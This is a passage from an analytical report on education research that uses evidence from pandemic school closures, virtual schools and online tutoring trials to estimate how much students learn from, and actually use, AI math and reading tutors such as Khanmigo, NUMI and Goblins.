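American scores stopped rising in both subjects in 2013 and then fell for years before the schools closed. Thomas Kane, the Harvard economist who helps lead the Scorecard, calls the pandemic "the mudslide that followed seven years of erosion". Donald (2026), in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*, points out that scores were already falling in 2019, which makes that year a misleading standard for a full recovery.

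Reading scores fell as much per year, on average, from 2017 to 2019 as they did from 2019 to 2022. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would therefore have predicted the whole fall in reading without knowing that there would be a pandemic. AEI's *Education Scorecard Looks Beyond Recovery* (2026) notes that the pandemic was a much bigger cause of losses in mathematics, although about 70 percent of districts had lower mathematics scores in 2025 than in 2015, compared with 83 percent for reading.

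This can be true even though remote districts did worse in English than their neighbours. Jack and colleagues measured students in spring 2021, before most had returned to a normal year, and some of the damage may have faded by 2022. The earlier decline might also have slowed without the pandemic. The district comparison is better evidence that remote teaching harmed reading at the time, but the long trend is a reason to doubt that this harm explains much of the gap today.

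The same problem arises with the international data. In *COVID-19, school closures, and student learning outcomes*, Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos (2025) address it by projecting a straight line from earlier PISA results and treating the departure from that line as the effect of the closures. This improves on comparing 2022 with 2018 directly, which would count a decline that was already under way as part of that effect.

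Published averages allow a crude version of this method. Schleicher's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* puts the ten-year change in OECD countries at −22 points for mathematics and −28 for reading. Subtracting the falls since 2018 leaves mathematics roughly flat between 2015 and 2018, and reading down by about 4 points. On that trend, reading would have lost about 5 points by 2022, so only about 5 of the 10 points it lost are unexpected. Because mathematics had been roughly flat, all 15 points it lost are unexpected. Both subjects fell by about 24 points between 2018 and 2025, so the unexpected fall during the pandemic makes up around 60 percent of the total in mathematics and 20 percent in reading. These percentages are only a guide, because two rounds of tests are a weak basis for a trend and the group of countries changes slightly between rounds.

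A departure from the trend also reflects anything else that changed at the same time. Andreas Schleicher, who runs the OECD's education work, told K-12 Dive that the pandemic is "not a compelling explanation" for a decline that began much earlier and hasn't stopped. He notes that there is no simple relationship between how long a country's schools closed and how its reading scores later changed. But the 15-year-olds who took PISA in 2025 were about ten when the schools closed. If closures did more lasting harm to younger children, some of that harm would appear only in the 2025 results. Worse attendance and changed attitudes to school may also be delayed effects of the pandemic.

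Nobody has established what else is responsible, and Kane says, "We don't have a definitive answer." The Scorecard researchers suspect social media and the weakening of rules that held schools accountable for test scores, but Chalkbeat (2026) gives evidence against both explanations. Scores have also fallen in early grades, where few children use social media. Accountability seemed to help mathematics most, while the most persistent declines are in reading.

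On this evidence, it is reasonable to attribute more than half of the present gap in mathematics, and perhaps a fifth of the gap in reading, to the pandemic. Remote teaching itself accounts for less of each gap than the pandemic as a whole.

### The starting estimate

For a high-income country, a forecaster can start with a learning deficit of 0.12 SD and a range from zero to 0.25 SD. A probability of about 90 percent is reasonable for that range, since it contains 35 of the meta-analysis's 38 studies from such countries. Splitting the 0.07 SD difference between subjects evenly around 0.12 SD gives estimates of roughly 0.15 SD for mathematics and 0.08 SD for reading. The reading estimate is less certain because some of that deficit may reflect the decline that began before the pandemic.

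These figures measure the whole pandemic's effect on a school system's average score, within about two years, compared with what pupils would have learned in normal times. The effect of remote teaching alone must be smaller. If remote teaching caused a little under half of the deficit, as data from American districts suggest for 2020–21, its share in mathematics would be about 0.07 SD. It could reach 0.15 SD only if nothing else about the pandemic had held children back. So 0.07 to 0.15 SD is a fair range for how much mathematics an average pupil in a rich country lost because lessons moved from the classroom to a screen at home. This range is not a starting estimate for Question 1, because pupils there keep their classroom and teacher and get an AI tutor as well.

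## Deciding which parts of the record carry over to AI tutors

The school closures changed many things in a child's life at once, and an AI tutor changes only some of them. Before using the loss of 0.07 to 0.15 SD in mathematics as evidence about AI tutors, a forecaster has to work out which changes the two share. That depends on whether pupils use the tutor during the school day, after school, or instead of going to school.

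### What the closures bundled together

Illness, quarantine and family money troubles came from the pandemic, so they don't carry over to AI tutoring, wherever pupils use it. The lower end of the range already excludes them.

Remote learning also separated pupils from their classmates. A child who uses an AI tutor in class still sits among other children but has less time to talk with them. Using the tutor after school doesn't reduce this contact. A child who learns from an AI tutor at home instead of attending school is separated from classmates, just as children were in 2020.

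Lost supervision is harder to rule out. During the closures, few students had someone checking every day that they were doing their work, and a child alone with an AI tutor after school is in much the same position. A classroom has an adult present, but that adult has to pay attention to what is on the screens. The Hechinger Report cites Matthew Kraft, a tutoring researcher at Brown University, as saying that online tutoring needs school staff in the room to keep students on task, even though those students have a human tutor on the screen.

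Teaching time also shrank during remote learning. An after-school AI tutor leaves lessons unchanged, while one used instead of school removes nearly all human teaching. A tutor used during the school day takes time from another activity, and which activity it replaces matters a great deal.

That leaves the screen itself, which every use of an AI tutor shares with the closures.

### Adding to a teacher's work or replacing it

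The effect of an AI tutor depends partly on what pupils would otherwise have been doing:

effect = h × (g − r)

Here h is the number of hours a pupil spends with the tutor, g is how much the pupil learns in an hour with the tutor, and r is how much the pupil would have learned in the hour it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil spends 20 hours with a tutor that teaches 0.004 SD an hour. If the pupil would otherwise have been watching television, r is zero and the gain is 0.08 SD. If the same tutor replaces lessons that teach 0.003 SD an hour, the gain is 0.02 SD, and if those lessons teach 0.005 SD an hour, the pupil loses 0.02 SD.

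A trial that compares a tutor with usual practice measures the difference between g and r directly. The Tennessee gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, for example, is how much more students learned than they would have in the usual remedial sessions. A school that used the same package in place of its main mathematics lessons might get a quite different result.

The closures give a rough idea of how bad that could be. A fully remote year lowered American pupils' mathematics scores by about 0.34 SD compared with a fully in-person one. If a school gave one mathematics lesson in five to an AI tutor that taught no better than remote lessons did, and the harm were proportional to the time, its pupils would lose about 0.07 SD, as much as pupils gained from the Tennessee package. This is a pessimistic case, because these pupils would still have a teacher and classmates around them.

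### Experiments on online and in-person classes

Most students choose whether to study online, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of studying online. In autumn 2020, the United States Military Academy at West Point brought its students back to campus but had to limit the number in each classroom. To avoid the self-selection problem, Kofoed, Gebhart and colleagues (2024), in *Zooming to Class*, randomly assigned 551 students in a compulsory economics course to online or in-person sections. Twelve instructors each taught both formats, with the same syllabus and homework, and every student took the exams online in a dorm room.

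Both groups lived on the same campus, faced the same virus and had to attend every class. Illness, stress and teaching time were much the same for everyone, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of learning through a screen.

The online students' final grades were 0.215 SD lower, or about 1.7 points out of 100. *Zooming to Class Slows Student Learning*, the researchers' own article in Education Next, breaks this down by type of work. The gap was 0.21 SD for daily homework, which was graded only for completion, and 0.13 SD for the final exam, which is the better measure of how much students had learned. Online students also rated their ability to concentrate at 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for in-person students, and their connection to classmates at 2.2, compared with 2.7, even though all the students lived together.

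Class size may explain some of this gap, since online sections had room for 18 students and in-person sections for only 12, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Kofoed and colleagues, 2022). The gap narrowed over the semester, and by the final exam it was no longer statistically significant. Students with weaker school records lost more (0.27 SD in the bottom quarter, 0.15 SD in the top half), but the sample was too small to show that this difference wasn't due to chance.

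The researchers consider their result a lower limit on the harm because West Point students are unusually disciplined. That seems right for a student who has to manage alone at home. But West Point's small classes give students more personal contact than they would get at most colleges, so they had more to lose by going online.

Replacing only part of a course appears safer than replacing all of it. An earlier experiment by Alpert, Couch and Harmon randomly assigned economics students to a live course, an online course or a blend of the two. According to *In-person versus online instruction* (2023), the online students scored lower than the live class, but the blended students did not. If this holds for schools, the calculation above overstates the harm of handing over one lesson in five.

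*Distance Learning in Higher Education* (Cacault, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment that shows most clearly why it matters what on-screen teaching replaces. In 2017, the researchers streamed the lectures of eight compulsory courses at the University of Geneva. Of the 1,459 students, some had access to the stream every week, some never did, and most had it in randomly chosen weeks. All of them could still attend in person. The researchers matched each exam question to the week when its material was taught, so they could compare each student's performance on material from weeks with and without access to the stream.

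Access lowered the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points for students in the bottom fifth by high school grades and raised it by 2.5 points for those in the top fifth. On average, students answered 55 percent of questions correctly. To explain the opposite effects, Cacault and colleagues use a simple model of how students learn:

performance = β^γ × effort

Here β is a student's ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is higher for less efficient ways of learning. Suppose γ is 0.5 for attending class, 1 for watching the stream and 2 for studying alone. These values are illustrative and don't come from the researchers. For each unit of effort, a strong student with β = 0.9 gets 0.95 in class, 0.90 from the stream and 0.81 alone, while a weak student with β = 0.4 gets 0.63, 0.40 and 0.16.

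Now suppose it snows heavily on the day of a lecture. Without a stream, the strong student stays at home with the textbook, because missing class does little harm, and the weak student attends anyway. With a stream, both stay at home and watch. The strong student rises from 0.81 to 0.90 because the stream replaces an absence, while the weak student drops from 0.63 to 0.40 because it replaces a lecture.

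The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful. Only about a tenth of the students with access used the stream in a given week, so an average effect of 2 points implies an effect of around 20 points on those who watched, which is large for one lecture. The direction of the effects is easier to believe because it fits the model and the West Point results.

### Full-time virtual schools

American families could choose full-time online schooling long before 2020. Many virtual schools are charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. Education Week (2015) reported on the first comprehensive national study of online charter schools, which then enrolled about 200,000 full-time students at about 200 schools in 26 states. Each year, these students fell behind similar students elsewhere by the equivalent of 72 days of learning in reading and 180 days in mathematics. An American school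 year has about 180 days, so the average online student made almost no measurable progress in mathematics.

A later study, *A Closer Look* (Woodworth, Raymond and Lee, 2024), found smaller but still very large losses of 58 days a year in reading and about 125 in mathematics. Of the 135 online schools in the study, two did significantly better in reading than the public schools they were compared with, and one did in mathematics. Yet more than a third of the online students made larger gains than their matched peers.

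These studies matched students on recorded characteristics rather than assigning them at random. A child may move to an online school because of illness or trouble at the old one, and records may not show this, so some of the loss could have happened anyway. But it would take a very large hidden difference to explain a loss of most of a year's mathematics learning. For a school that replaced its teachers with AI tutors and sent pupils home, virtual schools would be the natural reference class, and the starting estimate would be a loss.

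### Tutoring by video

Some children did learn a lot online during the closures, with help from a human tutor. When Italy closed its schools in March 2020, two economists set up a free program that matched struggling pupils in grades 6 to 8 with volunteer university students. There were more applicants than places, so they randomly assigned tutors to 530 of the 1,059 pupils. J-PAL's *Improving Educational Outcomes through Online Tutoring during Schools Closures in Italy* explains that the tutors helped with homework set by teachers. The tutoring therefore supplemented remote lessons, which nearly all the teachers were giving live by June. Tutored pupils were also more likely to attend those lessons regularly.

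Carlana and La Ferrara (2025), in *Apart but Connected*, found that individual tutoring, typically three hours a week, raised pupils' mathematics performance by 0.22 SD. Pupils received an average of only 17 hours over 34 days. Some pupils who needed help in several subjects were randomly assigned six hours a week, and their mathematics gains were about twice as large. More than a year later, these pupils still scored 0.24 SD higher on the national mathematics test.

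The program ran again in 2022, when schools were open, and the gain was 0.20 SD. This is the most useful result of the period for forecasting, because it shows that the tutoring worked about as well alongside ordinary schooling as it had alongside remote lessons. The benefits to pupils' well-being and aspirations did not return. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlana and La Ferrara (2024) suggest that a tutor matters less for these outcomes once children have other people around them.

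Spain's program began after schools reopened. Gortazar, Hupkau and Roldán (*Online tutoring works*, 2023) tested eight weeks of after-school mathematics tutoring for pupils from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, mostly with qualified teachers who each taught two pupils at a time. Test scores rose by 0.26 SD. Hupkau, Gortazar and Roldan-Mones (*Online tutoring can transform education for disadvantaged students*, 2024) put the cost at about €300 per pupil and describe the tutoring as a complement to classroom teaching, not a substitute.

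The regional government of Navarre then ran the program itself, without the founders. Calle, Gortazar and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilot to Policy*, randomly assigned 1,344 pupils in 46 schools and found a gain of 0.11 SD on the mathematics test, less than half the original effect. The program still offered three hours a week for eight weeks. But the pilot had chosen its tutors through a highly selective teaching charity, while Navarre hired supply teachers from an existing list, and pupils missed some sessions. A forecaster should expect a similar drop when a school system takes over an AI tutor from its developers, although the software will stay the same when the staff change.

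University students benefited from online tutoring as well. *Tutoring in (Online) Higher Education* (Hardt, Nagler and Rincke, 2022) describes an experiment at a German university that was teaching remotely. The researchers offered randomly chosen students a place in a small online study group, which a more senior student joined every other week. Students who got the offer earned around 30 percent more credits in the subjects covered than those who didn't.

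### Tutoring by phone

In countries where few homes had internet access, researchers tried teaching by ordinary phone calls. A trial in Botswana that combined texted mathematics problems with weekly calls to work through them raised learning by 0.12 SD. *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports later randomized trials of the same approach with over 9,000 primary pupils in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Pupils received a 20-minute call each week for eight weeks. The callers tested them often and adjusted the teaching to what each child could do.

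Calls and texts together produced an average gain of 0.32 SD, while texts alone produced 0.08 SD. The share of pupils who could do a division problem rose from about 15 percent to 28 percent. Pupils also improved at fractions, which the calls hadn't covered. Government teachers did at least as well as staff from charities.

The 0.32 SD gain is not a good estimate for an AI tutor in a rich country. The calls totaled less than three hours, and the test covered a few basic operations that many of the children couldn't yet do. The gains were largest in Uganda and the Philippines, where schools stayed shut for almost two years and the comparison group had very little teaching (r in the formula above was close to zero).

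A similar program of tutoring calls in Sierra Leone did not raise scores in mathematics or reading, whether the callers were government teachers or private school teachers. Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested it with 4,399 primary pupils, who were due a 15-minute call in each subject every week. Each pupil kept the same two teachers throughout, one for each subject.

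The amount of tutoring doesn't explain the difference. Sierra Leone's pupils received between seven and ten mathematics calls on average, or 105 to 150 minutes at the planned length. In the five-country trials, between 70 and 80 percent of pupils took part each week, which comes to around 110 to 130 minutes per pupil on average.

The content of the calls is a more likely explanation. Callers in Sierra Leone followed a script that reviewed the latest lesson on national radio, whatever the child already knew, and a third of the pupils with tutors never listened to the radio lessons. Crawfurd and colleagues consider other explanations, including the callers' skill, though the later success of government teachers in Nepal and the Philippines counts against that. They also point out that the successful programs had asked families to opt in, while Sierra Leone's tried to reach every pupil in its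 schools. If that explains the difference, tutoring is less likely to work when it is given to a whole school system.

A Kenyan study found that 15-minute tutoring calls had no benefit for mathematics. Pupils took the time for the calls from other studying, so tutoring that was meant to add to their studying partly replaced it.

### What the successful programs had in common

In most of these programs, each child worked with a particular person at an agreed time, alone or in a very small group, and the teaching adapted to what that child could do. Because these conditions varied together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Pupils in Sierra Leone had a familiar voice and a weekly call, and those two were not enough on their own.

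The evidence on group size is mixed. In Italy in 2022, individual tutoring raised mathematics performance by 0.20 SD and small-group tutoring raised it by 0.11 SD. In Navarre, however, groups of three did about as well as pairs. An AI tutor works with one student at a time at no extra cost, so it has the better arrangement in either case.

An AI tutor can also, in principle, respond to the individual child. Before assuming a benefit, a forecaster should check whether a given product actually finds out what a pupil doesn't understand or just follows the current exercise, as Sierra Leone's callers followed the radio. The school has to set the fixed time, because software can't reserve a place in the timetable. An AI tutor plainly fails to meet the condition of being a particular person.

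### Whether improvised teaching is a fair comparison

Defenders of AI tutors can object that remote learning was an emergency measure. Teachers had days to prepare, many had hardly used digital tools before, and they mostly tried to reproduce a classroom on a screen. Companies have spent years designing AI tutors for individual use, so the failures of 2020 may be weak evidence of how well these tutors will work.

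The closures give this objection some support, since the learning deficit seems to have grown little after the first few months. The narrowing gap at West Point also suggests that students and instructors adapt.

But virtual schools had chosen to teach online, had years to improve, and often let students work at their own pace, and most of their students still fell far behind. Geneva's lecturers taught as they normally did, on a professional streaming platform, and weaker students still did worse when they had access to the stream. So poor preparation explains part of the harm from remote learning, but these results still count against the idea that children can do without school.

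The objection is much stronger when the tutor supplements school. A streamed lecture can't respond when a student misunderstands something, and none of the experiments on online classes tested a program that could. The closest evidence about responsive teaching comes from the tutoring trials, where teaching through a screen doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle.

### Whether the tutor has to be human

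Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that the distance programs that worked depended on people, so their success may not be evidence about software. The gap between phone calls and text messages seems to support this, but the calls also gave children more teaching and let the caller react to their answers, and an AI tutor can do both. Calle and colleagues mention a more direct comparison, in which a program encouraging high school students to train as teachers became less effective when chatbots replaced its human promoters. But those chatbots followed fixed rules, and their job was to persuade students rather than teach them.

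Human warmth was probably not the main reason tutoring worked, because the programs' effects on children's feelings did not match their effects on learning. In Italy, the well-being benefits disappeared in 2022 while the gain in mathematics barely changed. The Spanish pilot raised scores without improving pupils' motivation or their liking for mathematics. In Navarre, some tutors, chosen at random, received 12 hours of extra training in emotional support. Their pupils became more interested in mathematics and more satisfied with life, but they learned no more mathematics than other tutored pupils.

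A person can also matter by making sure that the child turns up. Only about 5 percent of the Italian pupils with a tutor never started, and most families in the phone trials answered week after week. Khanmigo relied on students to start sessions themselves, and they mostly didn't. In Ghana, pupils had two Rori sessions a week and made large gains without a human tutor in the conversation.

This suggests that the lack of a human tutor reduces how much students use an AI tutor more than how much they learn from each hour. The conclusion is tentative because none of these trials compared a human tutor with an AI giving the same lessons at the same times. If it holds, the human programs are evidence that tutoring through a screen can add to what students learn in school, but they don't show that students will attend AI tutoring as reliably.

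### What carries over

| Part of the record | Does it carry over to AI tutoring? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, quarantine and family stress | No | The pandemic caused these, not the teaching |
| Better well-being from having a tutor | No | In Italy this benefit disappeared when schools reopened |
| Loss of classmates | Only if the tutor replaces school | Pupils keep their classmates when they use it in class or after school |
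| Loss of teaching time | Only for the lessons the tutor replaces | The net effect depends on what those lessons would have taught |
| Lack of supervision | Yes at home, partly in class | An adult in the room helps only by watching what pupils do |
| Large losses in full-time virtual schools | Yes, if the tutor replaces school | Years of preparation did not prevent them, though hidden differences between students may explain a part |
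| Gains from extra tutoring through a screen | Probably, but smaller | Italy's gain held up with schools open, while Spain's fell by more than half under government management |
| Benefit of matching lessons to the child's level | Probably, if the product does it | The successful phone programs did this and Sierra Leone's did not, but they differed in other ways too |
| Poorer concentration in online classes | Uncertain | West Point tested group lessons by video, not a conversation that requires answers |
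| High attendance at tutoring sessions | Uncertain | Human tutors expected the child at a set time, and with an AI tutor the school has to arrange this |

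## Estimating how much students will use the tutor

In the formula for lasting effect, h is the average hours of use among students with access to the tutor. Schools can easily find out how many students have a login and how many minutes the timetable sets aside, but neither number measures actual use.

### Participation during the closures

Two weeks after Los Angeles closed its schools in March 2020, about 15,000 high school students had done no schoolwork online and more than 40,000 were not in daily contact with their teachers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 L.A. high school students are AWOL online* (2020). The district kept tracking secondary students in one of its online applications until late May, and PACE (2020), a California education research centre, reports that participation rose over those weeks but never reached 100 percent.

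A single click in the Los Angeles Unified School District's online platform was enough to count as participating, according to an outside report described in the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD students suffered ‘alarming’ academic harm during pandemic, report says* (2021). Such a record does not distinguish a student who clicked once from one who worked for four hours.

Chicago's figures have a similar weakness. Chicago Public Schools (2020) listed an average of 85 percent of students as "contacted" each week from mid-May to the end of the school year. Completed work is a better measure, because the student has to do something. At one high-poverty elementary school on the city's South Side, almost 90 percent of students turned in at least one graded assignment during a week in May, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago schools are watching this student engagement metric closely. Here’s why*. That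 share is impressive in the circumstances, but one assignment might take only twenty minutes. Many districts had no figures at all. The Los Angeles Times (2020) surveyed 45 districts in Southern California and found that few had tracked participation.

These numbers are shares of students who passed a low threshold, so a forecaster can't convert them into hours. They are more useful as a ceiling on the share of students who will use the tutor. Even when the work was compulsory and came from the children's own teachers, a noticeable minority did none of it in a given week, and presumably fewer students would use an optional tutor.

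Live teaching may have helped. Aguilar, Galperin and colleagues (2021), in *Live Instruction Predicts Engagement in K–12 Remote Learning*, surveyed families in a large southern California district and found that elementary students with more hours of live instruction were more engaged. A survey can't establish that the live lessons caused this, but the finding agrees with results from tutoring programs of the same period, where a particular person expected the child at a set time.

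### Optional help and the 5 percent problem

In spring 2021, Aspire Public Schools, a group of charter schools in California, gave 7,000 middle and high school students free, unlimited access to human tutors. A student could open a chat on a mobile device and ask for help in any core subject. An AI tutor works in much the same way when a school simply makes it available. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* reports that only 19 percent of the students ever asked for help.

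*The inequity of opt-in educational resources and an intervention to increase equitable access* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2022) reports a randomized trial of whether reminders would help, with 4,763 of these students. Messages to students alone had no effect. Messages to students and their parents together raised use by 46 percent, but use was so low to begin with that only about a quarter of students ever logged on. The quality of the tutoring doesn't seem to have been the problem, because students who used it became more likely to pass all their courses. Aspire's usage was also higher than in some school systems, which have reported usage of on-demand tutoring below 2 percent, according to The Hechinger Report.

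Practice software has the same difficulty, since few students use it as much as recommended. In *The 5 Percent Problem*, an article in Education Next, education adviser Laurence Holt looked at studies of popular mathematics programs. A Khan Academy study covering 99 districts found an effect of 0.26 SD for students who used the program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7 percent of students did. Studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL reported effects of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for students who used them as recommended, and Holt says the share who did so was similarly low.

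If the program caused the whole 0.26 SD and everyone else gained nothing, the average effect across all students would be

0.047 × 0.26 = 0.012 SD.

The true average could be higher, because students who practise for 15 minutes a week probably learn something. It could also be lower, because students who choose to practise a lot are often more motivated and might have gained anyway.

The 5 percent figure depends on how much weekly use is recommended and on what teachers do. Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox that found differences in use came more from the practices of teachers and schools than from students' preferences. So 5 percent is a sensible starting estimate for the share of students who will reach 30 minutes a week when a school only makes a program available. The share should be much higher if the school schedules time for the program.

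### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The schools in Hamilton County scheduled time for the tutor. The trial there randomly assigned 28 of 53 grade groups to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. In the daily remedial sessions, students worked in groups of roughly four to eight, with a teacher or specialist in the room. Khan Academy chose each student's exercises based on their latest test scores. Khanmigo would offer hints and questions but not answers.

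Under these conditions, assigned students averaged 30 minutes of practice a week, about what Khan Academy recommends. Students still in the remedial sessions averaged 38 minutes over the two years and 45 minutes in the second year. Attendance was 94 percent in both the assigned and the comparison grades, so the program changed what students did in the sessions but not how often they came.

But the students seldom talked to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched the second-year messages of 563 students to the exercises they were working on. They divided the work into exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Over the year, 96 percent of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student sent messages on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake, when a tutor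 should be most useful.

Few of the messages contained much mathematics:

| Type of message | Share of all messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to a question from Khanmigo, such as a number | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

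The 563 students sent 94,485 messages during exercises. If 14.5 percent of these contained a question or some reasoning, students sent an average of about 24 such messages each over the whole year. The typical student sent fewer, because a small number of heavy users raise the average. Oreopoulos and Low interpret the bare answers cautiously. Khanmigo asks short questions, so its design may call for short answers, and a student who types "6 x 8" could be thinking hard.

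The assignment effect was 0.020 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second. The difference could easily be chance, although students also practised more in the second year. Over both years the effect averaged 0.062 SD per school year, with a standard error of 0.035 and a 95 percent range of about −0.01 to 0.13 SD. The effect was slightly clearer when the researchers measured gains term by term, which gave them more data. It was then 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, with a standard error of 0.6.

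Oreopoulos and Low credit most of this gain to the practice rather than the conversation. The gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Within the assigned grades, students who mastered more skills improved more on the test, by 0.015 SD for each extra skill per week. Students who had more chats also improved slightly more, but not when compared with students who had mastered the same number of skills.

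That last comparison is weaker than it looks. If a conversation helps a student master a skill, the count of skills includes that benefit, so holding the count constant removes the effect the researchers are looking for. Students also chose how much to chat, and some may have chatted more because they were stuck. The low number of serious exchanges is a better argument against the conversation explaining the whole second-year gain, because a couple of dozen thoughtful messages, plus some short answers and clicks, would have to achieve as much as a typical year of practice software. The trial still can't rule out that Khanmigo contributed something.

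In January 2026, the chat began opening by default. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in the share of exercise sessions with a message, the share with both a mistake and a message, or the number of messages students sent once they had started. No group kept the old version for comparison, so a general loss of effort in spring might have hidden a small improvement, though probably not a large one.

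### An AI reading tutor, with and without helpers

Scheduled time doesn't guarantee practice either. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary students. In one district, children in grades 1 to 5 were supposed to use the tutor in an after-school program, and in the other, children in grades 1 to 3 were supposed to use it during the school day. Both districts expected at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. The tutor's maker says children usually start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week.

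Some children worked alone and others had a human helper. The helpers were program staff in the after-school district and middle school students in the other district. They encouraged the children and dealt with technical problems but didn't teach reading. They also led a check-in and a short reflection, which left about 15 minutes of each session for the tutor.

Of the children left to work alone, 39 percent after school and 47 percent during the school day never used the tutor. Average use, including these children, was 2.2 minutes a week after school and 5.2 minutes during school. In weeks when children logged on, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes during school. The overall averages are low mainly because most children did not log on in most weeks.

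Helpers added about one minute of practice a week after school, a borderline significant increase, and 4.4 minutes a week during school. Over the whole program, this came to roughly 22 extra minutes after school and 98 during school. Reading scores did not improve, as expected with so little extra practice. Carly Robinson, who led the study, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." The trials also couldn't have measured the tutor's own effect, because every child in them had access to it.

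The school seems to have affected use more than the helper did. At one of the two schools that used the tutor during the day, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, compared with 3 minutes at the other. Only 13 children worked alone at the first school, so the difference may reflect one keen teacher, though keen teachers could plausibly explain high use in general. Nobody knows why so many children didn't log on. Robinson suggests that some may have found the tutor dull, or that teachers may have given them other work, which could have been just as valuable.

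Human support looked more promising in an earlier study of mathematics software in three middle schools. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) found that students who had human tutors as well as the software used the software more and became more proficient than students who had the software alone. However, the study did not assign students at random. Robinson and colleagues also point out that students in earlier research of this kind had the whole session to use the software.

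### Whether better design will raise use

Khan accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo but largely blames the first version. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he writes that his remark about a "non-event" referred only to that version. In his response to the Tennessee trial, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he partly blames an interface that waited for students to act. Oreopoulos is less sure that the interface is the main obstacle. He told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but most students don't use it that way.

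Small design choices can discourage students. Holt describes a program that counted watching an explanatory video as taking a hint and deducted points for it, so few students watched the videos. The failed change of January 2026 was also modest, because the chat window opened by itself but the student still had to write something.

A tutor can instead step in after every mistake. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built an AI tutor called NUMI and tested it with more than 6,000 middle school students in the same Tennessee county. After a student's first mistake, NUMI went through the solution step by step without waiting for a request. A random half of the students got NUMI with their exercises, and the other half saw only a worked solution when they made a mistake. The researchers also required a random half to answer three questions in a row correctly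 before moving on, to give them a reason to understand their errors.

Students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule attempted about ten questions in the first exercise. Over those questions, they averaged 2.3 of these walkthroughs, asked twice for help getting started, and clicked about three times for further explanation. About 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about mathematics. By contrast, the median Khanmigo user sent no messages in five out of six exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. NUMI's help took time, so students got through fewer questions, but after a mistake they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right.

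This is the best evidence that design can increase the amount of tutoring students receive. But students used NUMI for just one class period. They knew a test would follow a week later, and their teachers had asked them to work silently and not to guess. We don't know whether they would still read the walkthroughs in the fifth month. Even in that lesson, with help appearing automatically, more than half of the students never typed anything substantive.

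Goblins, an AI math tutor, has had a much longer but non-randomized test. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could type, draw on a whiteboard, or talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in English or seven other languages. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, which Barshay considers noteworthy because the usual figure is 5 percent. Only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week. The first figure is higher because its threshold is lower. Two problems a week came to just over 50 in the year, which would take about four hours at five minutes each. If teachers choose the problems well, those four hours may be worth more than four hours of ordinary practice, but they are still a small amount for a school year.

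Khan Academy's product tests also can't show whether more students will start conversations with Khanmigo, because they measured only what happened after a conversation had begun. One change cut the average wait for a reply by three seconds. Another gave Khanmigo a fuller record of recent conversations and raised the share of exchanges in which students were actively thinking by about 5 percent.

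On this evidence, better design will probably increase tutoring per hour of practice much more than it increases the number of hours. Software can start a walkthrough by itself, but it can't stop a school from cancelling a session for an assembly or make a teacher open the laptops. Voice and familiar characters might make students want to practise longer, and Goblins is a reason to take that seriously, but nobody has yet tested Goblins against a version without those features.

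### From the timetable to hours of use

To estimate h, a forecaster can start with the timetable and take off the losses in order:

h = scheduled hours × share delivered × share used

The share delivered is the fraction of scheduled time when the session takes place and the student is there. The share used is the fraction of that delivered time the student spends working in the program.

Suppose a district gives an AI tutor to all its seventh graders, in three 30-minute sessions a week for 36 weeks. The scheduled time is 3 × 0.5 × 36 = 54 hours. Assume that setting up accounts and testing take up 8 of the 36 weeks, that teachers hold 85 percent of the remaining sessions, and that students attend 93 percent of those. The share delivered is then

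28/36 × 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.61,

which leaves 33 hours. If students spend half of each session working in the program and the other half logging in, listening to the teacher or daydreaming, h is about 17 hours.

An estimate like this is likely to be too high because it includes only the losses that someone thought of, so the forecaster should check it against programs that recorded actual use. The averages below include students who never logged on.

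| Program | Scheduled minutes per week | Minutes used per week | Share of scheduled time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy in Tennessee, all assigned students | 125–200 | 30 | 15–24% |
| Khan Academy in Tennessee, students still in the sessions, year 2 | 125–200 | 45 | 23–36% |
| AI reading tutor during school, with helper | 60 | 9.7 | 16% |
| AI reading tutor during school, alone | 60 | 5.2 | 9% |
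| AI reading tutor after school, with helper | 60 | 3.2 | 5% |
| AI reading tutor after school, alone | 60 | 2.2 | 4% |

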